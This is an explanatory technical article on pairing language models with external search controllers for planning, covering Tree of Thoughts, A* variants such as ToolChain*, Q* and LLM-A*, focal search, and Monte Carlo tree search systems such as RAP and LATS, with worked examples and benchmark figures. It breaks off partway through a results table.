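# Language models with external search and working memory for planning: costs and blind spots

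## What does a search controller add to a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds one token to the text, and repeats. When prompted for a plan, such as a delivery route or a sequence of robot movements, it writes the plan the same way, from the first step to the last. Since 2023 researchers have also built systems in which an ordinary program outside the model, the search controller, manages the planning. The controller prompts the model for possible next steps, and often for a score of how promising each one looks. It keeps several unfinished plans and selects which of them to extend. Chess programs and route planners have searched like this for decades, but using a language model to suggest and score the steps is new.

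### A planning problem with three blocks

*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal. Usually each action also has a cost, so one plan can have a lower cost than another.

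The standard toy example is Blocksworld. Some blocks stand on a table, and the only action is to move one clear block (one with nothing on top of it) onto the table or onto another clear block. Suppose A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

Now suppose a model begins its answer with "move B onto C". This looks like a good start because B on C is half of the goal, but it leaves A at the bottom of a three-block tower. The model can go on to an illegal move, or it can take the tower apart by moving B to the table and C to the table, then move B onto C and A onto B. The second option takes five moves instead of three, and the mistaken first move stays in the plan. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of answering single-trajectory decoding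 and points out that it limits recovery from early errors.

A search controller still has the starting state. If moving B onto C turns out badly, the program drops that branch and tries another first move, and the final plan leaves out the abandoned moves. This works as long as the system can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator or a puzzle and impossible in some other settings. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, classes goal-oriented dialogue among the tasks with irreversible actions, because the system can't take back what it has said to a customer. In such tasks, the search has to run on predicted states before anyone acts.

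### The five parts

Papers in this field use many names for the same components, but they divide the work among those components fairly consistently. Li calls the proposer a "policy" and the world model a "transition model", while other authors call the evaluator a discriminator, a value function or a reward model.

| Part | Receives | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | The problem and a state | Candidate next actions |
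| World model | A state and an action | The resulting state, or an error if the action is illegal |
| Evaluator | A state or a partial plan | A score, such as an estimate of the moves remaining |
| Search controller | Candidates, new states and scores | The next partial plan to extend, or a finished plan |
| Working memory | States, scores and failed attempts during the search | Those records, when another part needs them |

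A language model can fill the first three roles, and some systems use one model for all three, with a different prompt for each. In Blocksworld, a few lines of code make a better world model than a language model does, because the rules are exact.

In one round of search on the three blocks, the controller sends the starting state to the proposer, which returns the three legal moves: C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. The world model works out the three resulting arrangements. The evaluator estimates how many moves each one still needs; a perfect evaluator would return 2, 3 and 4, in that order. The controller extends the first arrangement, and two rounds later a goal test (here, a simulator that executes the plan) confirms that the tower is built.

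The memory is useful even in a problem this small. Moving C to the table and then onto B gives the same arrangement as moving C directly onto B, so a controller that records visited states can skip the second visit. Many language-model systems cannot do this easily. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, observes that they usually store a state as the text of all steps so far, which only implies the current arrangement. Two different texts may describe the same arrangement of blocks, and Sharon considers reliably detecting such duplicates an open problem.

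Only the controller keeps track of the search tree. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so every request has to contain the problem description, the whole partial plan, and an instruction such as "suggest a next step" or "estimate the number of extra steps required".

### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known early system of this kind is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. It searches over "thoughts", stretches of text that each make one step of progress, such as a line of arithmetic or a word in a crossword. It uses one prompt to have the model propose thoughts and another to have it rate them. The algorithm that issues these prompts and backtracks is external to the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses.

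One of its test problems was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with three arithmetic operations to make 24. The model lists possible operations, then labels each set of leftover numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program converts the labels to numerical scores. The program searches breadth-first, handling all partial solutions of one length before longer ones, and keeps only the highest-scoring few at each step. Ordinary code then checks whether the final expression equals 24.

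The system used depth-first search for crosswords, which take up to ten steps. This search follows one partial solution until its rating drops below a threshold, then returns to the most recent alternative. A third task, creative writing, has no answer that code could check, so the model judged the finished text as well as the drafts.

These versions recover from mistakes to different degrees. The breadth-first program guards against mistakes by keeping several candidates at once rather than by backtracking, and Sharon notes that a candidate outside the best few is dropped for the rest of the search. The depth-first program does return to earlier choices, but it doesn't revisit branches it has discarded. In both programs, a wrong rating can remove the only route to a solution.

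### Search in the model's own text

In the Blocksworld story above, everything the model writes is part of its answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, to write out long working before the answer. In that working, a model can try putting B on C, find that A is buried, and start over, so that only the good plan reaches the user.

Some researchers train models to carry out the search themselves. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, a model that learned to imitate the steps of A*, a classical search algorithm, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Wei and colleagues add that good solutions found by an external search can be used as training data, which moves some of the benefit of searching into the model.

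One reason to keep the controller outside the model is that the search tree is then a data structure. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that a person can inspect which branches the program expanded and which it cut. A fixed rule also carries the scores from deep in the tree back to the first move. When a model searches in its own text, the tree is only implied, and nothing forces the answer to follow from it.

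In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to convert the reasoning text from each turn into a tree of the moves considered. More search was associated with more wins. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at the higher of two effort settings.

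But the trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with the 4 to 6 that earlier work had inferred for people playing the same game. The deeper parts also seemed to have little effect on which move the models chose. Chen and colleagues fitted several rules for choosing a move to the extracted trees. A "full-tree" rule passed values up from the deepest positions, as a chess program would, while a "myopic" rule scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted the choices better for every model they analysed. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the working also suggested that the chosen move depended mostly on the shallow parts.

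This is evidence from one board game, and from models that disclose their full working, which leaves out the strongest proprietary ones. Newer models may use their lookahead better. Still, it identifies a failure that an outside controller with a sound rule for passing up values does not share. If a position four moves down is lost, the score of the first move falls, because the code computes it that way. (Whether the evaluator can recognise a lost position is another matter.)

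Combining the two kinds of search is awkward. An outside controller needs steps at which it can branch, but *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) reports that "thinking" models tend to sketch the whole solution in an unstructured preamble. On the paper's commonsense task, an older, smaller model with outside search beat a 120-billion-parameter thinking model that answered by majority vote over several samples. The task did not test planning, so the result is weak evidence about which approach plans better.

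### Tokens, time and hard problems

Moving the search outside the model raises the questions of what resources the controller needs and whether its memory corrects the model's judgements or only stores their results.

Tokens are the usual measure of cost. Providers charge for both input and output tokens, and computation grows with the number of tokens. In a search, the token count rises quickly because every call includes the problem description and the number of partial plans can multiply at each step. A controller that keeps three successors of every state has generated 39 partial plans by the third move and 88,572 by the tenth. If it keeps only the best five at each depth, it retains at most 50 over ten moves, but it may discard the right one.

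Latency, the time from receiving a problem to returning an answer, does not necessarily follow the token count. A system with enough hardware can score thirty sibling states at once, but it must reach the state after the third move before it can propose a fourth. Search order also affects latency. Model servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, and Sharon points out that depth-first search reuses these because it keeps extending the same text. Jumping between branches can force the server to redo work, although newer serving software lets branches that begin with the same text share its results.

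Some problems take a lot of computation because no fast exact method for them is known. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed "yes" solution is quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026, although Anthropic published a computer-checked proof in November that settles its algebraic analogue, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so small instances, and many large ones, can be easy.

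Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard. Finding a plan of any length is trivial, because one can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. With *m* blocks this takes at most 2*m* moves, and a computer can produce the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem. Gupta and Nau also give a fast method whose plans are at most twice as long as the shortest. When blocks are in one another's way, some have to be moved to the table temporarily, and the hard part is choosing which ones to move so as to waste as few moves as possible. A system that reliably produces valid Blocksworld plans has therefore not solved an NP-hard problem unless those plans are also the shortest.

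### When the scores mislead

A local optimum is a plan that no small change improves, though a better plan exists. The three-block problem has one. Suppose the evaluator counts how many of the two goal conditions hold, A on B and B on C. The one-move plan "B onto C" scores 1, and the other two opening moves score 0. Adding, dropping or replacing a single move in that plan never raises its score to 2, so a program that accepts only improvements stops with A at the bottom of the pile.

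Sharon expects this trouble most in systems that write one complete answer and then revise it repeatedly, since their revisions are seldom large enough to get away from a bad first draft. Keeping several partial plans helps if the right one is still among them. A better evaluator helps more. Gupta and Nau's method also improves its score one step at a time, but it counts a block as in place only if everything underneath it is in place too. Putting B on C therefore earns no credit while C is on A, and the method solves this three-block problem in three moves.

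A blind spot is a systematic error in the model in which the proposer leaves out an action that a good plan needs, or the evaluator underrates it. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, the only solution is 5 × (5 − 1/5), so the search has to pass through a fraction. If the proposer offers only whole-number steps, the search will never find the solution. The search also fails if the evaluator labels 0.2, 5 and 5 "impossible", because the controller then discards that branch.

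Chance omissions are less serious than blind spots. Sampling makes a model's suggestions vary, so a second request from the same state may bring up the missing move. With a blind spot, further requests mostly return the same wrong options. Separate scoring may not catch the error either. In the systems Sharon surveyed, all the estimates of progress came from learned approximations rather than an explicit model of the problem, in some cases from the same language model that made the suggestions. A model that never suggests dividing 1 by 5 may well rate the result poorly too.

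A closed list is a form of working memory that records the states the search has already expanded. It stops the program from trying the same whole-number combinations twice, but it contains nothing about the fraction because the search never reached it. If the memory returned the failures to the proposer, with a note that every whole-number route had failed, the model might try division, or it might still propose another whole-number step.

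## How does A* search work when a language model estimates the remaining cost?

A* search repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. If the estimates are never too high, A* is guaranteed to return a lowest-cost plan. Since 2023, several systems have taken the estimates from a language model or from a network trained on its output, but those estimates are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

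### The two lists

For every state *n* it reaches, the program stores g(n), the lowest cost of any route found so far from the start to *n*. The heuristic h(n) estimates the cost from *n* to the goal. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of a complete plan through *n*. On a road map, g is the distance driven and h can be the straight-line distance to the destination.

The program keeps an open list of states that it has generated but not yet expanded, and the closed list of states that it has expanded. It then works as follows:

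1. Put the starting state on the open list.
2. Pick the state on the open list with the lowest f.
3. If that state is a goal, stop and return the plan that led to it.
4. Otherwise move it to the closed list and generate its successors. Put each new one on the open list with its g and f. If a successor is already on one of the lists and this route to it is cheaper, record the cheaper route, and reopen the state if it was closed.
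5. Return to step 2.

The program stops when a goal has the lowest f on the open list, rather than when it first generates a goal, so that it can still find a better route.

### Why the estimates must not be too high

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. In route planning, straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic finds a lowest-cost plan.

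Let C be the cost of an optimal plan, and suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs more. A* has not followed the optimal plan to its end, so some state *n* on that plan is still on the open list with the correct g(n). Since h(n) is at most the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most C. The goal A* is about to return has no remaining cost, so its f equals the cost of the returned plan, which is more than C. But A* always picks the state with the lowest f, so it would have picked *n* first.

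The proof assumes that costs add up along a plan, that every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, and that expanding a state produces all its successors. A language model that proposes ten next actions breaks the last assumption, so any guarantee covers only the plans that can be built from its proposals.

Estimates that are too low slow the search but don't make the plan worse. For example, setting h to zero everywhere is admissible, but the program then expands states in order of their cost from the start state, without favoring those closer to the goal.

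Estimates that are slightly too high do limited harm. Suppose h is never more than (1 + e) times the true remaining cost. Then the state *n* in the proof has an f of at most (1 + e) × C, so A* returns a plan that costs at most (1 + e) times the optimum, or 20% more than the optimum when e = 0.2. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) proves a sharper bound: the excess cost is at most the largest overestimate at any state on a cheapest path, provided the program may reopen closed states. Overestimates elsewhere don't affect this bound, and they can save time by keeping the search away from bad routes.

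### One wrong estimate

Take a map with a start S, a goal and two towns in between. The route through A costs 1 and then 2, for a total of 3. The route through B costs 2 and then 2, for a total of 4. A language model estimates the remaining costs:

| State | g | Model's h | True remaining cost | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A* expands S, puts A and B on the open list and picks B. Expanding B generates the goal with g = 4, h = 0 and f = 4. A is still on the open list with f = 6, so the program picks the goal and returns the route of cost 4 without expanding A.

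The program had A in memory the whole time, along with the correct cost of reaching it, but it did not explore A because the model estimated the remaining cost from there at 5. Any estimate below 3 would have led to the cheaper route, so an overestimate of almost 1 would have been harmless. The model's estimate for B was exactly right, but this did not prevent the error.

The bounds hold here, but they are loose. The model overestimated A by 3, so the sharper bound allows a route of cost 6. The estimate was 2.5 times the true value, so the other bound allows 7.5. To state either bound in advance, we would need to know how far the model overestimates. Measuring that requires the true remaining costs, which the search is meant to find.

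Even networks trained on exact distances sometimes overestimate the remaining cost. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small networks on simplified versions of Rubik's Cube, using a table that listed every state's exact distance to the goal. With a standard training objective, the networks overestimated the distance for 0.2% to 15% of states, depending on the version. An objective that penalises overestimates reduced this to 0.009% or less. A general language model facing a new task has not been trained on a table of exact distances for that task or with a penalty for overestimating.

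### ToolChain*

*ToolChain\** (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2023) applies A* to plans made of API calls, the commands one program uses to operate another. One task is to find a four-room townhouse, mobile home or co-op to buy in Pittsburgh on a budget of $1,385,000. The plan sets the location, chooses buying over renting, enters the other criteria and starts the search. The buy-or-rent call has to come after the location call and before all the others.

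Each node in the search tree is one API call, and its state is the task description plus the calls before it. In each round, the program picks the unexpanded node with the lowest f, samples ten possible next calls from the language model, merges duplicates and computes costs for the new nodes.

API calls have no natural price here, so Zhuang and colleagues constructed one from two scores between 0 and 1. The first, *m*, measures how closely the plan so far matches a plan in a long-term memory of successful plans. It is the length of the longest sequence of calls that the two share in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter plan, and the program uses the best match in the memory. The second score, *v*, is the share of the ten samples that proposed this call. The cost of the step is a weighted geometric mean of the two complements:

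step cost = (1 − m)^α × (1 − v)^(1 − α)

With the default α of 0.5, the step cost is the square root of the product. A call with m = 0.75 that four of the ten samples proposed has a step cost of √(0.25 × 0.6), or about 0.39. g is the sum of the step costs along the plan.

The remaining cost has the same form:

h = (1 − p)^β × (1 − i)^(1 − β)

The value *p* also comes from the memory and measures how far into past plans this call usually appears. A call that tends to come fourth out of five gets 0.8. If the memory doesn't contain the call, the program uses the value for the call with the most similar text. The "imagination score" *i* comes from the model, which writes out the rest of the plan it expects. If the plan has three calls so far and the imagined full plan has six, *i* is 0.5. Zhuang and colleagues chose this method over asking the model for a score directly because models tend to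 give overconfident scores. With these two values and β = 0.5, h is √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.32.

The long-term memory thus affects both terms of f. It starts with the benchmark's example plans and grows as the system solves tasks, so it carries information from one problem to the next, unlike a closed list.

Even a perfect search would only find the lowest-cost plan, which here means the one that most resembles past successes and that the model proposes most often. That plan is plausible but may not be correct. The guarantee can also fail because h can be too high. If plan length is counted in calls, any partial plan whose calls appear in the same order in a stored plan has m = 1, so its latest step has zero cost. If all the remaining steps also have zero cost, any positive h is an overestimate, and no factor (1 + e) can account for it. Zero-cost steps also break the assumption that every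 action has a positive minimum cost, which the proof needs to show that the search ends. ToolChain* uses a step limit to end the search instead.

Since h never exceeds 1, it can't overestimate the remaining cost by more than 1. If the step limit does not interfere, the plan returned still costs at most 1 more than the cheapest plan in the tree. This bound is weak because, at 0.39 a step, a five-call plan costs only about 2.

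Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. The tool tasks came from four sets in the ToolBench benchmark: home search, trip booking, Google Sheets and household activities in a simulator. They also used GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the tool tasks averaged over the four sets.

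| Method | Tools, GPT-3.5 | Tools, GPT-4 | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 59.2 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 86.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 59.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 89.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 59.9 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 91.0 |
| ToolChain* | 68.5 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 93.5 |

Monte Carlo tree search, the closest competitor on the tool tasks, estimates a state's value by simulating continuations from it. It scored higher than ToolChain* on one of the four tool sets, Google Sheets with GPT-3.5 (62.9% to 61.4%).

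ToolChain* was also the fastest of the tree searches. On the tool tasks with GPT-3.5, it was 37.2% faster than the next fastest, breadth-first Tree of Thoughts. Zhuang and colleagues report that it was 415.84% faster than Monte Carlo tree search, or roughly five times as fast. They attribute this gap to Monte Carlo tree search's simulations, which call the model step by step until the plan ends, whereas ToolChain* expands only the next step. These comparisons use running time in seconds, not token counts. Writing a plan in one go was faster than any of the searches.

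Much of ToolChain*'s lead on the tool tasks may come from remembering past solutions rather than from a better search order. Zhuang and colleagues removed the parts of f one at a time, using GPT-3.5 on these tasks. Average success fell from 68.5% to 65.5% without the memory term in g, and to 65.0% without the memory term in h. Either change brings ToolChain* almost level with Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 64.8% and for which the paper describes no plan memory. Plan memory can't explain the arithmetic results, because ToolChain* ran without it there.

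Without h, the success rate was 62.3%. When only the imagination score was removed, so that h used the memory alone, it was 61.8%. The estimate of remaining steps from memory therefore helped only when combined with the model's imagined plan. Removing g lowered success the most, to 40.3%, because the search then favoured the shortest plans.

### Q*

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, used the same framework for mathematics and programming problems. A state is the question plus the solution so far, and an action is the next line of the solution, or the next 24 tokens when the model is writing code. The program looks for the highest value instead of the lowest cost:

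f = g + λh

The heuristic h is a learned Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total reward expected after taking a given action in a given state, and the optimal Q-value assumes the best choices from then on. The reward here is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a high Q-value means a correct answer still looks reachable. To get training data, Wang, Deng and colleagues had the model repeatedly complete partial solutions to training problems, and labelled each step with the best result that followed it. During the search, h is the highest predicted Q-value among six candidate next steps. The weight λ sets how much h counts relative to g, and it was 1 in all the experiments.

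The other term, g, estimates how good the steps so far are. For GSM8K, Wang, Deng and colleagues used the lowest score that any step received from a separate network trained to judge individual steps. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they set g to zero because that network's training data included MATH test problems.

Almost none of the A* guarantee carries over to Q*. Because Q* searches for the highest value rather than the lowest cost, h must never be too low, the reverse of the usual condition. A network fitted to sampled solutions can easily give estimates that are too low, for instance when the model rarely completes a good opening correctly. The GSM8K version also uses the lowest score along a path instead of a sum of costs, so the proof does not apply to it. Finally, the program stops at a finished solution without checking the answer, so it can return a wrong answer with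 a high score, whereas A* on a map at least returns a route that reaches the destination.

Wang, Deng and colleagues found that Q* improved accuracy more than re-ranking, in which the same learned Q-function only picks the best of several complete solutions. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 65.2% alone, 74.5% with re-ranking and 78.8% with Q*. Adding the step-judging network raised the Q* score to 80.8%. On MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7b scored 50.8% alone, 54.3% with re-ranking and 55.4% with Q*. Most of the gain on both benchmarks came from adding the Q-function, which re-ranking also uses. Q* also drew six candidates at every step while building six full solutions, so the comparison does not control for the number of tokens generated.

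### LLM-A*

In *LLM-A\**, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) returned to A*'s original use, finding a path on a map. They call the language model only at the start. It receives the coordinates of the start, the goal and the barriers, and returns a list of waypoints. Code deletes any waypoint inside an obstacle and adds the start and goal if they are missing. Then A* runs on the map with an extra term:

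f(s) = g(s) + h(s) + cost(t, s)

The last term is the distance from the point *s* to the current waypoint *t*, so the search favours points close to each waypoint in turn. When the search reaches a waypoint, the program switches to the next one and recomputes f for every point on the open list.

The ordinary h, a straight-line distance, is admissible. Adding the distance to the current waypoint makes it inadmissible, as Wang, Meng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. A point one step from the goal and ten steps past the current waypoint gets an estimate of 11 instead of 1. Their pseudocode also skips successors already on the closed list, so the program can't correct a route when it later finds a shorter way to a closed point. Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound requires that correction.

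LLM-A* still finds valid paths, because ordinary code makes every move, checks it against the obstacles, and will explore the whole map if it has to. Bad waypoints can lengthen the path or the search, but they can't send the path through a wall. On 1,000 problems, LLM-A* always found a valid path, and about 90% of its paths were as short as possible. The same models produced valid paths only 7.8% to 16.4% of the time when they had to write the whole path themselves.

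The best version, with Llama 3, needed 44.59% of the operations that plain A* needed, and its paths were 2.47% longer than the shortest ones. The paper's text describes the first figure as a reduction of 44.59%, but by the paper's own definition it is the share of operations used. The operation count excludes the computation that produced the waypoints.

Weighted A* is a simpler method that achieves part of this saving without a language model. It multiplies an admissible h by a number W, which makes the search greedier, and its plans cost at most W times the optimum, by the same argument as for (1 + e). *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality* (2019) confirmed in experiments on 568 problems that the plans are usually much closer to the optimum than this bound. LLM-A* behaves much like weighted A* once its target is the goal itself, because f then counts the distance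 to the goal twice. This is equivalent to a W of 2 if both terms are straight-line distances.

Wang, Meng and colleagues also tested a weighted A* whose weight W starts at 2 and shrinks during the search. It used 60.91% of A*'s operations, and its paths were 0.24% longer than the shortest paths. They ran LLM-A* with six combinations of model and prompt. Three needed fewer operations than weighted A* and three needed more, but all six produced longer paths. The language model therefore helps less than the comparison with plain A* suggests, at least for GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 model in these tests. A successor, *MMP-A\** (2026), adds multimodal perception.

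### Using the model's estimates without losing the guarantee

In all three systems, the uncertain estimate is part of f, which determines both where to search and when to stop. Li points out that A* loses its guarantee of optimality whenever h depends on states that a language model has generated, as it does with ToolChain*'s imagined plans. But classical search had methods for separating the choice of where to search from the decision to stop long before language models existed.

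Focal search guarantees a plan whose cost is at most *w* times the optimum, where *w* is a factor the user chooses, such as 1.5. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) applies it to planning for several agents at once. The program computes f with an admissible h, finds the lowest f on the open list, and considers only states whose f is at most *w* times that value. It may choose among these states by any second estimate, and *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) stresses that this estimate need not be admissible. A language model could therefore supply it, and the model's mistakes would slow the search without breaking the bound.

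In the example with towns A and B, suppose every road costs at least 1, so that h = 1 is admissible for both towns. Then f is 2 for A and 3 for B. With *w* = 1.5 the limit is 3, so both towns qualify, and the program expands B first because of the model's misjudgement. This generates the goal at cost 4, which is over the limit. Only A now qualifies, so the program expands it and finds the route of cost 3. With *w* = 2 the limit would have been 4, and the program would have returned the worse route, as the user's choice of *w* allows.

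*A-MHA\** (2025) combines several inadmissible heuristics with one admissible heuristic that supports the guarantee. It returns a first plan quickly and keeps improving it until time runs out. A language model can also write the heuristic once as code, as in *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search* (2026). *LeanPlan* (2026) adds proofs that such heuristics are admissible.

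Focal search needs an admissible *h* that doesn't come from the model's guesses. On a map, straight-line distance can serve as *h*. For a chain of API calls or a solution written in English, there may be no obvious lower bound except zero, and Wei and colleagues consider accurate, general heuristics for open-ended reasoning hard to design. Zero is a poor substitute because with *h* = 0 and *w* = 2, the program can't return a plan of cost 10 until it has expanded every partial plan that costs less than 5.

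## How does Monte Carlo tree search work with a language model?

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a state by running several continuations from it and averaging their results, whereas A* relies on a single estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. For every state in the tree, the program stores a visit count and an average reward, where a reward of 1 might mean that the trial reached the goal and 0 that it failed. The program uses these two numbers to choose where to start the next trial. The method is best known from programs that play Go, a game with a clear winner and moves that take little compute to simulate. With a language model, a single trial can take many model calls, and there may be no reliable way to tell whether it succeeded.

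### One iteration, step by step

The program repeats four steps until it reaches an iteration limit or finds a plan that passes a test.

The first step is selection. The program starts at the initial state and moves down the tree, using a formula to choose one child at each level, until it reaches a state it has not yet fully explored. Selection takes no model calls because the formula uses only stored numbers.

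Expansion adds one or more successors of that state. The proposer suggests actions, which takes at least one model call. If the language model is also the world model, it needs further calls to write out the resulting states. Most programs get alternatives by sampling the same model repeatedly. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2025), in *SYMPHONY*, argue that such samples vary little because they tend to follow one dominant line of reasoning, so they use a mixture of different models.

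The next stage is simulation, or the rollout. Classical programs often play random moves from the new state until the game ends. Random moves seldom complete a useful plan, so a language model usually picks the moves instead. If four moves remain and each needs one call to propose it and another to predict its result, the rollout takes eight calls. ToolChain* avoided these calls by expanding only the next step. Some newer systems also skip the rollout and have an evaluator score the new state.

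Finally, backpropagation sends the reward *r* back up the path. Each state on the path gets one more visit and a new average:

new Q = (old Q × (n − 1) + r) / n

Here *n* includes the new visit. For example, if a state has an average of 0.5 after two visits and the third trial succeeds, its average rises to 0.67. Backpropagation requires no calls to the language model.

Because the program averages the results of each move's continuations, a first move with one excellent continuation and several bad ones has a mediocre score early on. Its average rises once selection starts to favour the good continuation. A*, by contrast, keeps the shortest known route to a state, however many longer ones it has found.

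### The UCT rule

The usual selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. The program picks the child with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N / n)

Q is the child's average reward, *n* is its number of visits, N is its parent's number of visits, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favours actions that have earned high rewards, and the second favours actions with few visits. The weight *w* sets how much the second term counts.

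Suppose action *a* has an average of 0.7 after 8 visits and action *b* has 0.5 after 2, so N is 10. With w = 1:

- *a* scores 0.7 + √(2.303 / 8) = 0.7 + 0.54 = 1.24
- *b* scores 0.5 + √(2.303 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57

The program chooses *b* despite its lower average because two trials are too few to estimate its value reliably. If *b* keeps returning 0.5, the program visits it three times in a row before going back to *a*. With a weight below about 0.37, it would have chosen *a* instead. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If a weight suits rewards between 0 and 1, the program will explore far too little with it when rewards range from 0 to 100.

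On the map with towns A and B, one overestimate kept A* from ever expanding A. UCT recovers from a bad estimate more easily because the second term for a neglected action keeps growing as its siblings are visited. Suppose one action scored 0.1 on its only visit while its sibling averages 0.7. With w = 1, the neglected action gets its second visit after five visits to the parent. The second visit helps if the first score was low by chance, but an evaluator with a systematic error will return another low score, and UCT can then keep favoring the wrong action for a long time.

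In theory, UCT converges on the best action if it makes enough visits and the rewards reflect real outcomes. Language-model systems typically stop after a few dozen iterations, so the theory gives little assurance that they have found the best action. They also have no counterpart to A*'s proof that the returned plan is optimal.

### Where the model calls go

Three systems fit a language model into this loop in different ways. Hao and colleagues introduced RAP ("reasoning via planning") in 2023. Zhou, Yan and colleagues introduced LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2024). Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues presented the third system in *SPIRAL* at the AAAI conference in 2026.

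| Step | RAP | LATS | SPIRAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | No calls | No calls | No calls |
| Expansion | Model proposes actions and predicts their results | Model proposes actions; a real environment returns the results | Model proposes one action |
| Simulation | Model continues the plan in its own predicted world | Model continues the plan in the environment and scores the states | Model predicts one result and scores the action; no rollout |
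| Backpropagation | No calls | No calls | No calls |
| After a failed trial | Nothing further | Model writes a reflection on the failure | Nothing further |

### RAP: the model predicts the world

In RAP, the language model both proposes actions and serves as the world model. On the three-block problem, it might propose moving C to the table and then describe the new arrangement, with all three blocks on the table and clear. It then proposes the next action from that description. This lets the system look ahead without a simulator, which is useful for tasks that don't have one.

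The weakness is that the search relies on the model's predicted states even when they are wrong. If the model fails to track that C is still on A, the program may plan for an arrangement that doesn't exist. The chance of such an error grows with plan length. A model that predicts each new state correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets every state right in 74% of six-step plans and 54% of twelve-step plans. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticize RAP as suited only to tasks where the model can predict states accurately.

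RAP also branches at steps where one continuation is obvious. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) adds a check before each expansion, and if branching looks unnecessary, the program continues the current line. This reduced running time by up to 85% across three search systems, including RAP. *Chain-in-Tree* concludes that the savings came without loss of accuracy, but its Blocksworld results are mixed. One version of the check kept a substantial part of RAP's planning performance, while the other saved more time but suppressed so many branches that the plans got worse.

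### LATS: real feedback and written reflections

LATS uses real responses from the environment instead of predicted ones. The model issues a command, such as a web search or a click, and the program adds the response to the state. Each state is the text of the task plus all actions and responses so far. The program returns to an earlier state by sending the model the text from that point.

Resending old text resets what the model reads, but it doesn't undo an action such as a purchase. Zhou and colleagues therefore state that the method assumes the environment can be returned to an earlier state. This assumption holds in a test copy of a website but not in the customer conversations mentioned earlier.

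At each expansion the program samples several actions, five by default, and runs them. The model then scores each resulting state after seeing the response, and the program combines that score with a measure of agreement among the samples:

V = λ × (model's score) + (1 − λ) × (agreement score)

Like ToolChain*'s step cost, the agreement score favours actions that the model samples repeatedly. Simulation continues from the highest-scoring state until the trial ends, and backpropagation then uses the result the environment returns as the reward.

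If the trial failed, the model receives the whole transcript and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The program stores the failed attempt and the account, and includes both in later prompts to the proposer and the evaluator. Unlike a closed list, this kind of working memory can change what the model suggests next.

The scores below are percentages, all for GPT-3.5. They no longer show what current models can do, but they are still useful for comparing methods. HotPotQA consists of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions along a single path, and Reflexion adds repeated attempts with written reflections but no tree.

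| Method | HotPotQA, with search tools | HumanEval | MBPP | Game of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 32 | 56.9 | 67.0 | – |
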